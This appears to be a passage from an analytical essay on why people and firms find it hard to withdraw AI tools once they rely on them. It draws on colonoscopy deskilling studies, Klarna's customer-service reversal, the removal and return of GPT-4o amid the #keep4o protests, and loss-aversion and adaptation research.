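Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that introduced an AI tool for colonoscopy in late 2021. From then on, the examination date determined whether the tool was on, so the same doctors worked with it on some days and without it on others. The researchers compared examinations done without AI in the three months before the tool arrived with those done without AI in the three months after. The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies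 and had an average of 28 years of experience.

Before the tool arrived, the doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 patients. Afterwards, on days without AI, they found one in 22.4% of 648 patients, a drop of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). After adjustment for age and sex, the odds of finding an adenoma were 0.69 times what they had been. The number of advanced adenomas per examination did not change.

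The researchers did not assign the two periods at random, and other things besides the AI changed between them. Poland suspended its bowel screening programme in January 2022, which freed the centres to take more patients from their waiting lists. The centres performed 795 colonoscopies in the first period and 1,382 in the second, counting those with AI. The centre with the highest detection rate at the start also had the largest fall, which can happen by chance when an unusually good figure returns to normal. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, adds that the study did not report how long doctors spent inspecting the bowel, which strongly affects what they find.

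Even on days when the tool was on, the doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, compared with 28.4% before they had the tool. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that earlier trials may have exaggerated the benefit of AI because the doctors in them had got worse at working without it. But the detection rate may also have fallen because the second group of patients had fewer adenomas, or because busier doctors missed more of them with and without AI.

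*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) examines what happens after doctors stop using AI. Thirteen doctors at three Norwegian clinics performed a total of 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The researchers counted how often the doctors found a polyp of at least 5 mm.

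| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group did significantly worse after losing the AI than before getting it. For the experienced doctors, the odds of finding a polyp were 0.93 times the original odds, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.76 to 1.12. That range excludes a lasting fall as large as the one in the Polish study, although the two studies counted different growths.

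Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the Polish doctors' loss may have been temporary. Their own study can't confirm that, because its doctors used AI in every examination during the middle phase and nobody measured how well they worked without it. The experienced doctors may also have had little to lose, since the tool never helped them find more. Some of the inexperienced doctors performed fewer than 30 colonoscopies in the last phase, and by then that group had gained more than a year of ordinary practice, which could hide a loss.

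A third study supports the same conclusion. According to *Author commentary on Taishi Okumura et al* (2026), 53 doctors performed 4,712 colonoscopies over three years, some with AI and some without. In examinations without AI, doctors who had started with high detection rates kept improving, and the others showed no significant change. The doctors who improved may have done so through practice alone, like the inexperienced doctors in Norway.

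*The Silent Cost of Artificial Intelligence Assistance*, which introduced the idea of preference inversion, offers a theory that could fit these results. It calls the gradual handover of decisions "autonomy surrender". In this theory, people lose both the habit of actively deciding, which can come back within a session once they resume the work, and the underlying skill, which fades over weeks to years. The theory predicts that going back becomes difficult past a "surrender threshold" because the skill has weakened.

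If the Polish doctors did get worse, three months seems a short time for 28 years of skill to fade. Budzyń and colleagues suspect that the doctors became less motivated and less focused when working without AI. That would be the first kind of loss and would make the Norwegian results unsurprising. But no one has tested the theory, and it gives no figure for the threshold. Almost any pattern of loss and recovery could fit it until someone measures attention and skill separately.

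According to the theory, the danger is the delay while people relearn a skill, even though they relearn it faster than they first learned it. A software firm can usually postpone a release while its engineers relearn how to review code, but a surgeon whose AI system fails during an operation can't pause to relearn a skill.

### Telling loss aversion from switching costs

Because both explanations predict that firms will hesitate, we need situations in which their predictions differ.

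| Situation | If loss aversion causes the reluctance | If switching costs cause it |
|---|---|---|
| An equally good replacement is available | Little reluctance, because nobody loses the convenience | Reluctance in proportion to the cost of changing over |
| People have used the AI only briefly | Little reluctance, because reference points have hardly moved | Reluctance only if the firm has already cut staff or signed contracts |
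| Someone covers the full cost of going back | Reluctance remains until the payment is well above the cost | Reluctance ends |
| The firm has kept trained staff | Reluctance remains | Much less reluctance |
| A new manager takes over | Less reluctance, if she is not used to the convenience | The same reluctance |

The first row is right only if people care solely about what the AI does for them. If they refused an equally good replacement that was free and effortless to adopt, attachment would be a more likely explanation than hedonic adaptation or loss aversion. The second row would be wrong if the "instant endowment effect" found with mugs also applied to AI.

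Compensation is probably the clearest test of loss aversion, provided that it reaches the people who decide. If a regulator paid the coding firm for its lost output but the firm kept its target, the head of engineering would still lose her bonus. Her refusal to go back would look like loss aversion, even though nobody had compensated her for the bonus. For the test to work, the firm must also lower its target for the year.

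The reluctance of the developers in METR's study fits both columns, because METR's pay may not have covered their extra hours without AI.

### Firms that moved work back to people

In February 2024, the Swedish payments company Klarna announced that its AI assistant had handled two-thirds of customer service chats in its first month, doing the work of 700 full-time agents. In May 2025, its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, told Bloomberg that the company had focused too much on cost and that quality had suffered. He said Klarna would recruit people again so that customers could always speak to a human.

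Klarna changed course after more than a year of savings, but it kept the assistant. In November 2025, the company said the assistant was doing the work of 853 agents, more than before the change. Adding people was also fairly easy, because Klarna already bought in much of its customer service from outside contractors. Its managers therefore gave up little convenience and faced modest switching costs. Neither column of the table predicts much reluctance under those conditions, so the case does not count against the argument as it first appears to.

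Siemiatkowski also presented human service as a premium that Klarna was adding, and did not dwell on any savings it was giving up. The argument's third premise is that people judge withdrawal as a loss. His public statements can't show what he felt, but they do show that the change could be described as a gain.

Commonwealth Bank of Australia reversed course much sooner. In July 2025, it said it would cut 45 customer service jobs after introducing an AI voice system. It dropped the plan in August and apologised, after the employees' union argued that call volumes were rising. The staff had not yet left and the bank had used the system only briefly, so both explanations predict an easy reversal.

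McDonald's is a slightly harder case for loss aversion to explain. In 2024, it ended a test of AI order-taking that it had run with IBM since 2021 and that had reached more than 100 drive-through restaurants. Three years should have been long enough for restaurants to get used to the system, but employees could still take orders, so going back was easy. On the other hand, everyone knew that it was a test, and customers had posted videos of the system getting orders wrong, so there may have been little convenience to miss.

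In all three cases, the AI had disappointed the managers. The argument concerns an AI that is as useful as ever but turns out to be more dangerous than expected. Suspensions that AI laboratories made for safety are closer to that situation. Public cases are also a biased sample, because firms that consider going back and decide against it seldom say so.

### Keeping trained staff and practising without AI

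Trained staff would reduce the cost of going back and the time it takes. Whether a firm should pay for them depends on how likely it is to need them. Suppose the coding firm's agent earns it £200,000 a year, and a breach would cost £4.4 million. A new warning puts the yearly risk of a breach at 30%, but the firm needs six months to rebuild its review team. If it lets the agent carry on in the meantime, the expected loss from a breach is about £660,000 and the agent earns £100,000, so the expected net cost of the delay is about £560,000.

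If there is a 5% chance of such a warning in any year, avoiding the delay is worth £28,000 a year. That would not pay for a team of full-time reviewers, but it might pay for engineers to spend a few days each quarter reviewing code without help. The figure would be much higher for a hospital or a power company, where a failure could kill people.

In the Polish study, doctors worked without AI in nearly half of their examinations after the tool arrived, and their detection rate in those examinations still fell. If AI caused the fall, regular practice without the tool was not enough to prevent it. Measuring results might help more. Zhou's hospital tracks each doctor's detection rate and inspection time and helps those with low rates to improve. The coding firm could plant known faults in a sample of code and count how many its engineers find.

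What people practise also matters. In 2014, Stephen Casner and colleagues tested 16 airline pilots in a simulator without the usual automation. The pilots could still scan the instruments and control the aircraft by hand fairly well, but they had more trouble with mental tasks, such as tracking the aircraft's position without a map display. For software engineers, the equivalent mental task would be working out how an unfamiliar change could go wrong, and approving easy changes would not give them practice at it.

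Standby staff and practice would not lower the firm's output target or slow its competitors. Engineers would also miss the convenience just as much, unless regular days without the agent kept their reference point from fully adjusting to having it. The firm would need to set a lower target in advance, for example by agreeing that no manager loses a bonus over output during a safety withdrawal.

People might also be more willing to accept AI if they can see a way to reverse the decision. Wuttke, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Government*, asked about 1,200 people in the UK to read short descriptions of how the state handles taxes, welfare claims and bail decisions. Some read about human officials, and others about AI that brought clear benefits. Another group read about the same benefits plus a warning that the state would come to depend on AI and lose its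 human expertise.

Describing only the benefits raised trust in government from 3.21 to 3.71 but made people feel slightly less in control. Adding the warning about dependence lowered trust below its level for human officials. The sense of losing control rose to 5.43 on a seven-point scale, compared with 4.14 for human officials, and about two-thirds of people wanted the state to use less AI.

Other groups read warnings that nobody could understand the AI's decisions or challenge them, and these had about the same effect. People may therefore have been reacting to bad news in general rather than to irreversibility in particular. The experiment also had no version in which the state kept enough trained officials to take over, so it can't show that promising to do so would restore support. Participants judged a service described on a screen, and Wuttke and colleagues did not ask anyone to give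 up an AI service they had come to rely on.

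## The removal, return and retirement of GPT-4o

In August 2025, OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT, where it had been the standard model for over a year and people had come to rely on it. Users protested so strongly that OpenAI brought it back within days, though only for paying customers. Six months later, the company removed it again and did not reverse the decision. The response to the first removal seems to show that people won't give up an AI they are used to, but the second removal seems to contradict that.

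### From the first removal to the last

OpenAI launched GPT-4o in May 2024. Wu (2026), in *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*, calculates that it was ChatGPT's default model for 451 days.

On 7 August 2025, OpenAI released GPT-5 and retired eight older models from ChatGPT, including GPT-4o. Willison (2025), in *The surprise deprecation of GPT-4o for ChatGPT consumers*, points out that the older models disappeared from each account as soon as it received GPT-5. OpenAI wanted to get rid of a confusing menu, so GPT-5 came with a router, software that picks a model for each request. GPT-4o remained available only through the API, which programmers use to connect their own software to a model.

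The next day, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote on Reddit that GPT-4o would return for Plus subscribers and that the company would watch usage to decide how long to keep it. By 12 August, it was back in the menu for all paying users. Altman promised "plenty of notice" before any future removal. In another post, quoted in Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash*, he said that suddenly removing models people depended on in their work was a mistake.

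On 2 September, OpenAI announced that it would pass some sensitive conversations to a reasoning model, which works through a problem before answering, whatever model the user had picked, including GPT-4o. On 27 September, Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, confirmed that the switch could happen mid-chat. This started a new round of complaints.

On 29 January 2026, OpenAI (2026) gave 15 days' notice that it would remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT. It said that only 0.1% of users still chose the model each day, and that GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 now offered much of what people had missed. The retirement took effect on 13 February, but according to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*, business, enterprise and education customers kept GPT-4o until 3 April inside custom GPTs, which are versions of ChatGPT set up for particular tasks. On 17 February, OpenAI withdrew the API version that was updated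 to match the one in ChatGPT. Wu notes that in August 2026 programmers could still use an older version, from November 2024.

### What the protesters wrote

Many of the protesters posted on X under the hashtag #keep4o. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) collected the 1,482 English-language posts, from 381 accounts, that used the hashtag between 6 and 14 August 2025. Two researchers read every post and marked which of ten themes it contained. About 27% expressed attachment to GPT-4o, for example by calling it a companion, and about 13% expressed reliance on it as a tool, which Lai calls instrumental dependency.

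The 13% overstates how many people were writing about their work. Only 55 posts, or 3.7%, mentioned productivity. Most of the others in this group fell under "personal relevance", a theme that covers feeling respected, remembered and understood, which seems closer to attachment. The sample also depends heavily on a few people, since ten accounts wrote 28% of the posts.

Lai then tested whether people who felt deprived of a choice were more likely to talk about rights. Lai used word lists to grade how strongly each post described a loss of choice and, separately, to flag words such as "rights" and "democracy". Rights language appeared in 14.9% of the 1,410 posts with little or no mention of lost choice, and in 14.6% of the 41 that plainly said users could no longer choose. It rose to 51.6% among the 31 posts with coercive wording, such as "forced". The language of grief and betrayal did not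 rise in the same way.

That jump is based on 16 posts. Part of it may also come from the lists, because the published examples include "removed without consent" as a sign of coercion and "consent" as a sign of rights language. Lai says the lists were kept separate, but a single phrase might still have counted as both.

Lai's accuracy checks imply that human readers saw an explicit or forced loss of choice in about 340 posts, or 23%, while the lists flagged only 72. Complaints about lost choice were therefore almost as common as expressions of attachment, though the link between coercive wording and rights remains uncertain.

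Wu followed the same hashtag for much longer, from August 2025 to March 2026, and in 38 languages. Excluding replies, the collection contains 61,846 posts by 6,270 accounts, and 57,419 of the posts were clear enough to analyse. GPT-4o mini, a smaller relative of the disputed model, sorted the posts and found an explicit reason for keeping GPT-4o in 22,879 of them. It could assign up to two reasons to each post, so the shares add up to more than 100%.

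| Reason for keeping GPT-4o | Share of posts that gave a reason |
|---|---|
| Trust and continuity of the relationship | 36.7% |
| Style and quality of its responses | 30.6% |
| Users' rights and fair treatment | 29.2% |
| No equivalent alternative | 28.2% |
| Public value and social ethics | 25.2% |
| Personal support and a shared working history | 11.4% |
| Other | 1.6% |

Wu has so far checked the sorting of reasons on only 200 posts. Five language models and one human reader agreed reasonably well on the six main reasons, scoring between 0.61 and 0.72 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Wu has not yet checked the themes or the demands in the posts this way.

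Both studies describe what campaigners chose to say in public, which may not reflect their motives. Someone who missed GPT-4o as a friend might write about consumer rights because it sounded less embarrassing. People who were content with GPT-5, or who left ChatGPT without complaining, had no reason to use the hashtag.

Attachment may also vary between countries. *The GPT-4o Shock* (Naito, 2025) compared 150 posts from 8 and 9 August and found attachment in 78% of the 74 Japanese posts but 38% of the 76 English ones. Naito searched for the model's name, so the posts did not all come from campaigners. However, the sample was small, one person and an AI model did all the coding, and ambiguous posts went into the more emotional category. The gap is still wide enough to suggest that Lai's English-only sample understates attachment elsewhere.

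### Whether the replacement was worse

If GPT-5 was a worse product for these users, their anger needs no special psychological explanation. *GPT-5's model router ignited a user backlash against OpenAI* (Goldman, 2025) reports that developers complained about performance and that OpenAI said it had to fix faults in the router. William Falcon, who runs the AI company Lightning AI, thought people were upset mainly because GPT-5 was not noticeably better than earlier models.

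The switch to GPT-5 suited many users but left some worse off. Heidelberg University's *Your 5 is Not My 4o* notes that a large proportion of users praised GPT-5 as more professional and capable. Willison quotes a Reddit user who accepted that GPT-5 was better at coding and complex reasoning, but had used GPT-4o for creative work and role play and could no longer work the same way.

Many protesters said that the newer models had lost their empathy. Keeman and Keeman (2026) tested this claim in *Empathy Is Not What Changed*. They wrote 14 emotionally difficult conversations and ran each five times with GPT-4o, o4-mini and GPT-5-mini. An AI judge scored 2,100 replies from 1 to 10. The average empathy scores were 8.73, 8.80 and 8.83 respectively, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

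Other scores did change. GPT-5-mini was better at recognising a crisis than GPT-4o (9.20 against 8.41), but more likely to give advice best left to a professional. In a conversation with a 17-year-old who had a history of self-harm, GPT-4o's score for recognising the crisis fell to 3.6 in the early exchanges, while GPT-5-mini's never fell below 7.8. Keeman and Keeman suggest that users mistook this change in caution for a loss of empathy.

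The test is too weak to support that conclusion. Keeman and Keeman instructed every model to "be warm", which could easily have hidden differences in how warm the models were without that instruction. They tested the models through the API and did not include GPT-5.2, the model that ChatGPT users were moving to in February. Average scores were near 9 out of 10, which left little room for GPT-4o to score higher. The AI judge belongs to the first author's company, and nobody has yet compared its scores with those of human clinicians. The results show that a newer model can produce replies that score as empathetic, but users could still have been right that ChatGPT felt colder.

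OpenAI's statements partly support the users. In its January notice, the company credited their feedback with improving the personality of later models and said it was still working on "overly cautious or preachy responses". Fortune (2026) reported in February that users still found GPT-5.2 cold. It is therefore plausible that much of the protest arose because the replacement was worse, at least for some purposes.

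### Work, companionship and choice

Moving to another model disrupted some users' work. One creative professional quoted by Lai called losing GPT-4o without notice a huge blow to their business. OpenAI said it had restored the model partly because some subscribers needed more time to switch models for work such as generating creative ideas.

But such costs seem to have mattered less to the campaigners than other things did. Of the six main reasons in Wu's table, the closest to a switching cost is personal support and a shared working history, and it is the least common. Most of the posts that gave this reason also mentioned trust or the relationship. Only 2.3% of the posts Wu could analyse were mainly about alternatives, such as moving to another service or using the API, and another 6.7% were mainly about how OpenAI handled the transition. If the trouble of moving had been the main complaint,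 we would expect more discussion of how to move.

Despite that 2.3%, some campaigners did care whether a substitute existed. "No equivalent alternative" appeared as a reason in 6,448 posts, about 11% of those Wu could analyse. The people who wrote them were arguing that nothing could replace GPT-4o, so they had little cause to compare replacements. But the claim is ambiguous. A novelist who finds that GPT-5 writes flatter dialogue is complaining about quality, while someone who regards GPT-4o as a friend might reject any substitute, however good.

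The second kind of complaint is the best evidence for attachment. Some users had named their GPT-4o companion, and one wrote, "Without the 4o, he's not Rui." Loss aversion alone doesn't explain why someone would refuse an equally good replacement, as this user probably would. Attachment is also consistent with the 37% of reasoned posts that appealed to trust or the relationship, and with the grief in many of the Japanese posts.

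Reactance, which the psychologist Jack Brehm described in 1966, is harder to predict because it depends on who took the freedom away. A user might shrug off losing GPT-4o for a week to a technical fault, but be furious if OpenAI had switched it off for a week. Loss aversion alone predicts the same reaction to both, since the user is without the model for just as long.

The first removal met all the conditions for provoking reactance. OpenAI withdrew all the older models without consulting or warning users, many of whom were paying for access. "I want to be able to pick who I talk to," one user wrote. In Wu's data, appeals to users' rights appeared alone more often than any other main reason did, so for some people the lack of choice was enough reason to complain.

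The September dispute is a useful check, because people could still select GPT-4o but had less control over when they got it. Wu found 5,746 posts that objected to OpenAI's interference with how the model behaved, including the automatic switching. Of these, 39% also said that there was no equivalent alternative and 30% mentioned the style or quality of the responses, while only 15% appealed to users' rights. If anger at being overruled had been the main motive, the last figure should have been higher. People seem to have minded chiefly that the replies got worse. (The category also covers safety settings and other restrictions, so it is not a clean measure of the router dispute.)

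Less of the evidence points specifically to loss aversion. Everything the protesters wrote is compatible with it, but each of the other explanations accounts for some detail that it does not, such as the refusal of substitutes or the anger at OpenAI in particular. To find its contribution, researchers could let newcomers try both models for a week without telling them which was which, then ask how much they would pay to keep the one they preferred. If newcomers valued GPT-4o over GPT-5 as highly as long-time users did, the replacement was worse for that kind of use. If only long-time users put a high price on GPT-4o, getting used to it or growing fond of it must have made the difference. Asking those users to judge unlabelled replies would help to separate the two, since someone attached to GPT-4o by name might not recognise it unlabelled.

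### How well the argument's premises hold up

The campaigners don't fit the argument well, because it starts from a convenience that people stop noticing. After 451 days with GPT-4o as the default, they praised its warmth and humour in detail, as people do when they still enjoy something. They may have come to appreciate it only once it was gone, and posts written after the removal can't show whether they did. But when people are attached to something, their pleasure in it lasts or even grows, which is nearly the opposite of hedonic adaptation.

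There is better support for a shifted reference point. If a user's reference point moved 30% of the remaining distance each month, the rate used earlier, it would have moved more than 99% of the way to having GPT-4o by August 2025. In many posts, users did treat access to it as normal and its absence as something taken from them.

The reaction to the February retirement fits poorly with the view that expectations set the reference point. Altman had said in August that OpenAI would watch usage before deciding how long to keep the model. Anyone who took that as a warning should have felt less of a loss in February, yet Wu found that posting peaked around the final retirement. Users may have learned from the August reversal that protest works. If they expected OpenAI to give in again, they would have felt the loss more and had more reason to post.

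Campaigners clearly saw the removal as a loss. In their posts, they wrote farewells and accused OpenAI of betrayal, and hardly anyone described the change as a return to life before GPT-4o's release in May 2024.

Neither study measured whether the loss weighed more than the original gain. People had been willing to pay for the gain, too. Wu cites an estimate by Appfigures, which tracks app sales, that ChatGPT's mobile revenue rose by 22% on the day OpenAI announced GPT-4o. When the model came back for subscribers only, anyone on the free plan who wanted it had to start paying. A count of those who did would have shown something about their willingness to pay, but not how much money existing users would have accepted to give the model up. Only 1.1% of the posts that made a demand asked for compensation or a similar remedy.

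The posts also provide little evidence about firms. OpenAI gave organisations seven more weeks with GPT-4o in custom GPTs, and its *Legacy Model Access for Enterprise and Edu Users* describes a setting that lets enterprise and education customers keep some older models for a limited period while they adapt. Both arrangements deal with switching costs. An organisation that had built its procedures around GPT-4o would need the extra weeks even if nobody there was fond of the model.

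The argument concludes that people will tolerate a danger in an AI they already have, and OpenAI's own conduct offers an uncomfortable parallel. Shortly before first removing GPT-4o, the company had acknowledged that the model sometimes failed to recognise signs of delusion or emotional dependency. To Vima's *Inside OpenAI's decision to kill the AI model that people loved*, a reprint from the *Wall Street Journal*, describes the attempt to retire the model as coming amid press reports about users with delusions. OpenAI agreed to bring it back within a day of the protests.

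OpenAI restored a model with a known fault because its customers missed it. The company had also said it removed the model to simplify the menu, so we can't be sure that it withdrew the model for safety. Its managers could have restored GPT-4o because they worried about losing subscribers, even if they weren't loss averse about the model themselves. No one asked the users whether they would have accepted the same risk when GPT-4o was new.

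### Why the second removal held

The two removals differed in most respects. The February protest was larger than the August one, at least by number of posts. OpenAI retired the model despite a petition to keep it that drew more than 20,000 signatures, according to National Herald's *OpenAI retires GPT-4o, sparking backlash from devoted users*.

| | August 2025 | February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o's place in ChatGPT | Default for most users | An option that paying users had to select |
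| Notice | None | 15 days |
| Replacement | GPT-5, with a faulty router | GPT-5.2, with settings for warmth and tone |
| Time to try newer models first | None | Six months for GPT-5, about two for GPT-5.2 |
| Outcome | Back within five days for paying users | Permanent in ChatGPT |

The formal notice was probably the least important of these differences. Fifteen days is short for "plenty of notice". OpenAI gave GPT-5 users three months, according to Thurrott's *OpenAI to Retire Several Older Models From ChatGPT in February* (2026), and Platformer had argued in August for at least several months, except where a model might cause catastrophic harm. The notice also did not prevent a protest. Posting rose quickly after the announcement, and two weeks gave campaigners time to organise.

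People can stay attached to a model even when they get longer notice of its removal. In May 2025, Anthropic announced that it would retire several Claude 3 models, and it shut them off two months later. About 200 people then held a funeral for Claude 3 in a San Francisco warehouse. But notice lets people finish projects, save conversations and look for a replacement, so it should reduce the difficulty of switching more than it reduces grief.

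The six months in which both models were available look more important. Suppose that GPT-4o is worth 10 units to a user and the newer model 6, and that she is fully used to GPT-4o. If she loses it overnight, she is 4 units below her reference point. If she instead moves to the newer model in August while keeping the option to go back, her reference point falls towards 6. At 30% a month, the gap shrinks to about half a unit by February, and the final removal barely affects her. (It would shrink more slowly if, as Arkes and colleagues found with share prices, people adapt less readily to losses.)

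A user who kept choosing GPT-4o every day until 13 February would get no such relief and feel the full 4 units. The overlap would therefore reduce the number of people who felt a loss, but not the size of the loss for those who remained. That could explain how a tiny share of users produced a record number of posts. Attachment would produce the same pattern, because the most attached users would be the last to leave. The number of posts is also a poor guide to the number of people, since the average account in Wu's collection wrote almost ten posts.

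Better replacements helped too, but one of them was soon withdrawn. OpenAI said it had shaped GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 in response to users' feedback, but it retired GPT-5.1 from ChatGPT on 11 March, less than a month after GPT-4o, so anyone who had settled on GPT-5.1 had to move again. Some campaigners said no substitute would do. In a press release, the #keep4o community put GPT-5.2's success rate at meeting certain accessibility needs at 0%. It also credited Lai with a finding about users' neurology, which Lai's study did not investigate, so the release's figures may be unreliable.

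By February, OpenAI also had stronger reasons not to bring GPT-4o back. The Decoder's *OpenAI kills the AI model users loved too much* mentions lawsuits and reports that a victim-support group had collected about 300 cases of delusions related to chatbots, most of them involving GPT-4o. Keeping the model away risked upsetting a large part of OpenAI's customer base in August but far fewer people six months later, when continuing to offer it might also have led to higher legal costs. These changes could explain why OpenAI restored the model only the first time, even if users felt exactly the same about losing it both times.

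With so many changes at once, it is impossible to say how much each contributed. OpenAI changed the default first, left the old model available as an option, and removed that option once few people used it. A firm could withdraw autonomy from an agent in the same order, but this would take months, which may be too slow if the firm has just learned of a serious danger.

### What the 0.1% figure leaves out

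OpenAI justified the retirement by saying that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day. The figure is probably accurate, but most of the users it counts were on the free plan and could not choose GPT-4o. Thurrott notes that only paying subscribers had access to the model menu at the time.

The correction is simple. If q is the share of users who pay, and only they can choose the model, then

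share of eligible users choosing GPT-4o = 0.1% / q

If 5% of users paid, GPT-4o's share among those with a choice would be 2%. If 10% paid, it would be 1%. These percentages of paying users are illustrations, but any realistic percentage makes GPT-4o's following at least several times larger than OpenAI's figure suggests, though still a small minority.

The number of people who used GPT-4o is also uncertain. Fortune put it at about 100,000, based on an estimated 100 million daily users. OpenAI did not specify in its notice whether "users" means daily users or everyone with an account. Willison put the number of weekly users at 700 million in August 2025, and 0.1% of that would be 700,000. A daily count also misses people who used GPT-4o only once or twice a week.

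Some people who could choose GPT-4o may have preferred it but never bothered to select it. Willison observes that many people had used GPT-4o before August only because it was the default, and so never tried the stronger models in the menu. After August, the same inertia favoured GPT-5. Much of GPT-4o's earlier popularity, and some of its later unpopularity, may therefore reflect which model was the default. This is encouraging for anyone hoping to withdraw an AI system, because it means most people will follow a change of default without much complaint.

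OpenAI's figure is good evidence that the retirement would directly affect few people. It doesn't measure how much those people would mind, and they were the ones who had chosen GPT-4o over the newer models every day for six months.

### The permission that nobody took back

GPT-4o talked to people but did not merge code or move money on their behalf. When OpenAI retired it, ChatGPT's users lost a model they liked, but they could use its successor for nearly everything they had done before. The argument about autonomy concerns a different loss, that of the freedom to leave an AI unsupervised.

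The users who felt the loss of GPT-4o also didn't make the decision to remove it. A manager who learns that an agent carries a 3% risk must weigh the danger against her own convenience, and her answer reveals her withdrawing threshold. GPT-4o's users never faced that choice, because OpenAI decided for them both times and they could only object.

Attachment explains much of the #keep4o protest, but it would probably matter far less at the coding firm. If its managers restored review, the engineers would still have the same agent, with the same manner, writing the same code, so they would have nobody to mourn. They would, however, have to go back to reading a great deal of code, a burden GPT-4o's users never had to take back.

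## How people fare after losing access

If the coding firm restored review, its engineers would probably hate reading code for the first week, but they might hardly think about it a few months later. The barrier to withdrawal could therefore start high and become low in that time. Anyone who accepts the argument's first premise, that people get used to having a convenience, has to face the objection that they may also get used to doing without it.

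### How the loss would fade

The updating rule also applies to losses. After a year with the agent free to merge, the engineer's reference point is 9.9. When the firm withdraws the permission, her benefit drops to 0 and her reference point starts to fall toward it. The table uses the earlier speed of 30% a month and also a slower 18%, because the students in Arkes and colleagues' study adapted less readily to losses than to gains.

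| Months since withdrawal | Felt loss at 30% a month | Felt loss at 18% a month | Managers restore autonomy if K is below (at 30%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9 | 9.9 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 6.9 | 8.1 | 0.88 |
| 3 | 3.4 | 5.4 | 0.70 |
| 6 | 1.2 | 3.0 | 0.55 |
| 12 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.46 |

The last column applies the earlier threshold formula, with λ at 2.25, to a falling reference point. K is again the size of the danger relative to the benefit. On the day of the withdrawal, the managers would restore the agent's autonomy at any K below 1. Six months later, they would do so only if K were below 0.55. A firm that had struggled to withdraw the autonomy could therefore refuse to restore it after six months without it.

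Adaptation doesn't make the first day any easier. The managers have to decide while their reference point is still at 9.9, and later relief helps them only if they expect it. Adaptation matters more for whether a withdrawal lasts. A firm that reconsiders after a few days, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o, hears the complaints at their worst. Recovery may also be incomplete, as it was after some events in the panel studies.

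### What people expect a loss to feel like

In *Loss Aversion Is an Affective Forecasting Error*, Kermer, Driver-Linn and colleagues (2006) asked people to predict how they would feel about winning and losing in a gambling task. People expected a loss to affect them more than an equal gain, but when they gambled, losing hurt less than they had predicted. They explained losses away more readily, and dwelt on them less, than they had expected. Kermer and colleagues conclude that losses outweigh gains more in people's forecasts than in their experience.

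People make the same mistake well beyond gambling. Wilson and Gilbert (2005), in *Affective forecasting*, call it the impact bias, the tendency to overestimate how strongly and for how long a future event will affect one's feelings. One cause is that people forget how much else will be going on. An engineer who dreads having to review an AI's code again probably pictures herself reading code and leaves out the rest of her week.

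According to Sokol-Hessner and Rutledge (2018), people's happiness after a gain or loss is unrelated to how loss averse they were when choosing. If this is also true at work, the engineers who object most to review won't necessarily suffer most under it.

Loss aversion is still a barrier, because managers act on how bad they expect the loss to feel. But their reluctance seems to rest partly on a mistake, possibly a large one. In the model, a manager who expected every month to feel as bad as the first would overestimate the year's felt loss by a factor of more than three and a half. Seeing how another team did without the agent might correct her forecast.

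But a lost bet is over at once, whereas the engineers would miss the agent's freedom every working day. People also seem to accept a loss more easily when it is final. In 2002, Daniel Gilbert and Jane Ebert found that students who could not later exchange a photograph they had chosen liked it more than students who could. The coding firm can restore its agent's freedom by changing one setting, and the engineers may find the loss harder to accept as long as they know that.

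### Four weeks without Facebook

The best evidence on losing something people use daily comes from social media. In *The Welfare Effects of Social Media*, Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues (2020) asked 2,743 Facebook users before the US midterm elections of November 2018 how much money they would want for deactivating their accounts for four weeks. They selected those who would accept $102 or less, according to City A.M.'s *Every day, we vote with our clicks that we value Facebook*, and paid a randomly chosen part of that group to leave. They checked that these people stayed off Facebook and compared them with the rest of the group.

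People who left Facebook spent less time online and more time watching television alone and seeing friends and family. They knew less about the news but were less politically polarised, and they reported higher well-being. Once free to return, they used it considerably less than the comparison group did, and the difference persisted.

They also put a lower value on it. Chicago Policy Review's *Are We Better Off with Less Social Media?* gives the fall in the price people wanted for staying off as 14%. If their reference point had begun to move towards life without Facebook, that is what we would expect. Suppose that someone who fully counts on having Facebook asks λm to give it up, and someone who doesn't count on it at all asks m. If the reference point has moved a fraction g of the way, the price is

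m[λ(1 − g) + g]

A 14% fall means g is 0.29 if λ is 1.96, the average Brown and colleagues found, and 0.42 if λ is 1.5. So the reference point would have moved 29% to 42% of the way in a month. The 30% speed in this section's table falls in that range, but this is a coincidence, because the figure was made up.

The shift is unlikely to be the whole explanation. Under the updating rule, a felt loss shrinks towards zero but never becomes a gain, yet these people ended up happier than those who had kept Facebook, though the payment may account for a little of that. Some had probably learned that they were better off without Facebook, and others had lost the habit. People who lose a coding agent that really saves them hours are less likely to find that they are better off without it.

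The experiment also withdrew access gently. People agreed to it in exchange for payment and knew that it would last four weeks, so they had little cause for reactance. The comparison excluded users who wanted more than $102, who presumably had the most to lose. An employer who revokes a permission can't exclude such people. Even among those who took part, the price they asked for giving up access was still six-sevenths of the original after a month.

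### Italy's block on ChatGPT

Italian users lost access to ChatGPT involuntarily. On 31 March 2023, the country's data protection authority acted against it over privacy, and OpenAI cut off users there until 28 April. ChatGPT had been available for only four months, but under the updating rule that is long enough to bring the reference point to 7.6 out of 10.

Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023), in *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology*, followed more than 8,000 programmers in Italy, Austria and France on GitHub, a site for storing and sharing code. Their preferred measure of output was the release, a version of a program ready for others to download. Releases are rare, so they recorded only whether each person made one on a given day. They compared the first Monday and Tuesday of Italy's block on ChatGPT with the same days a week earlier.

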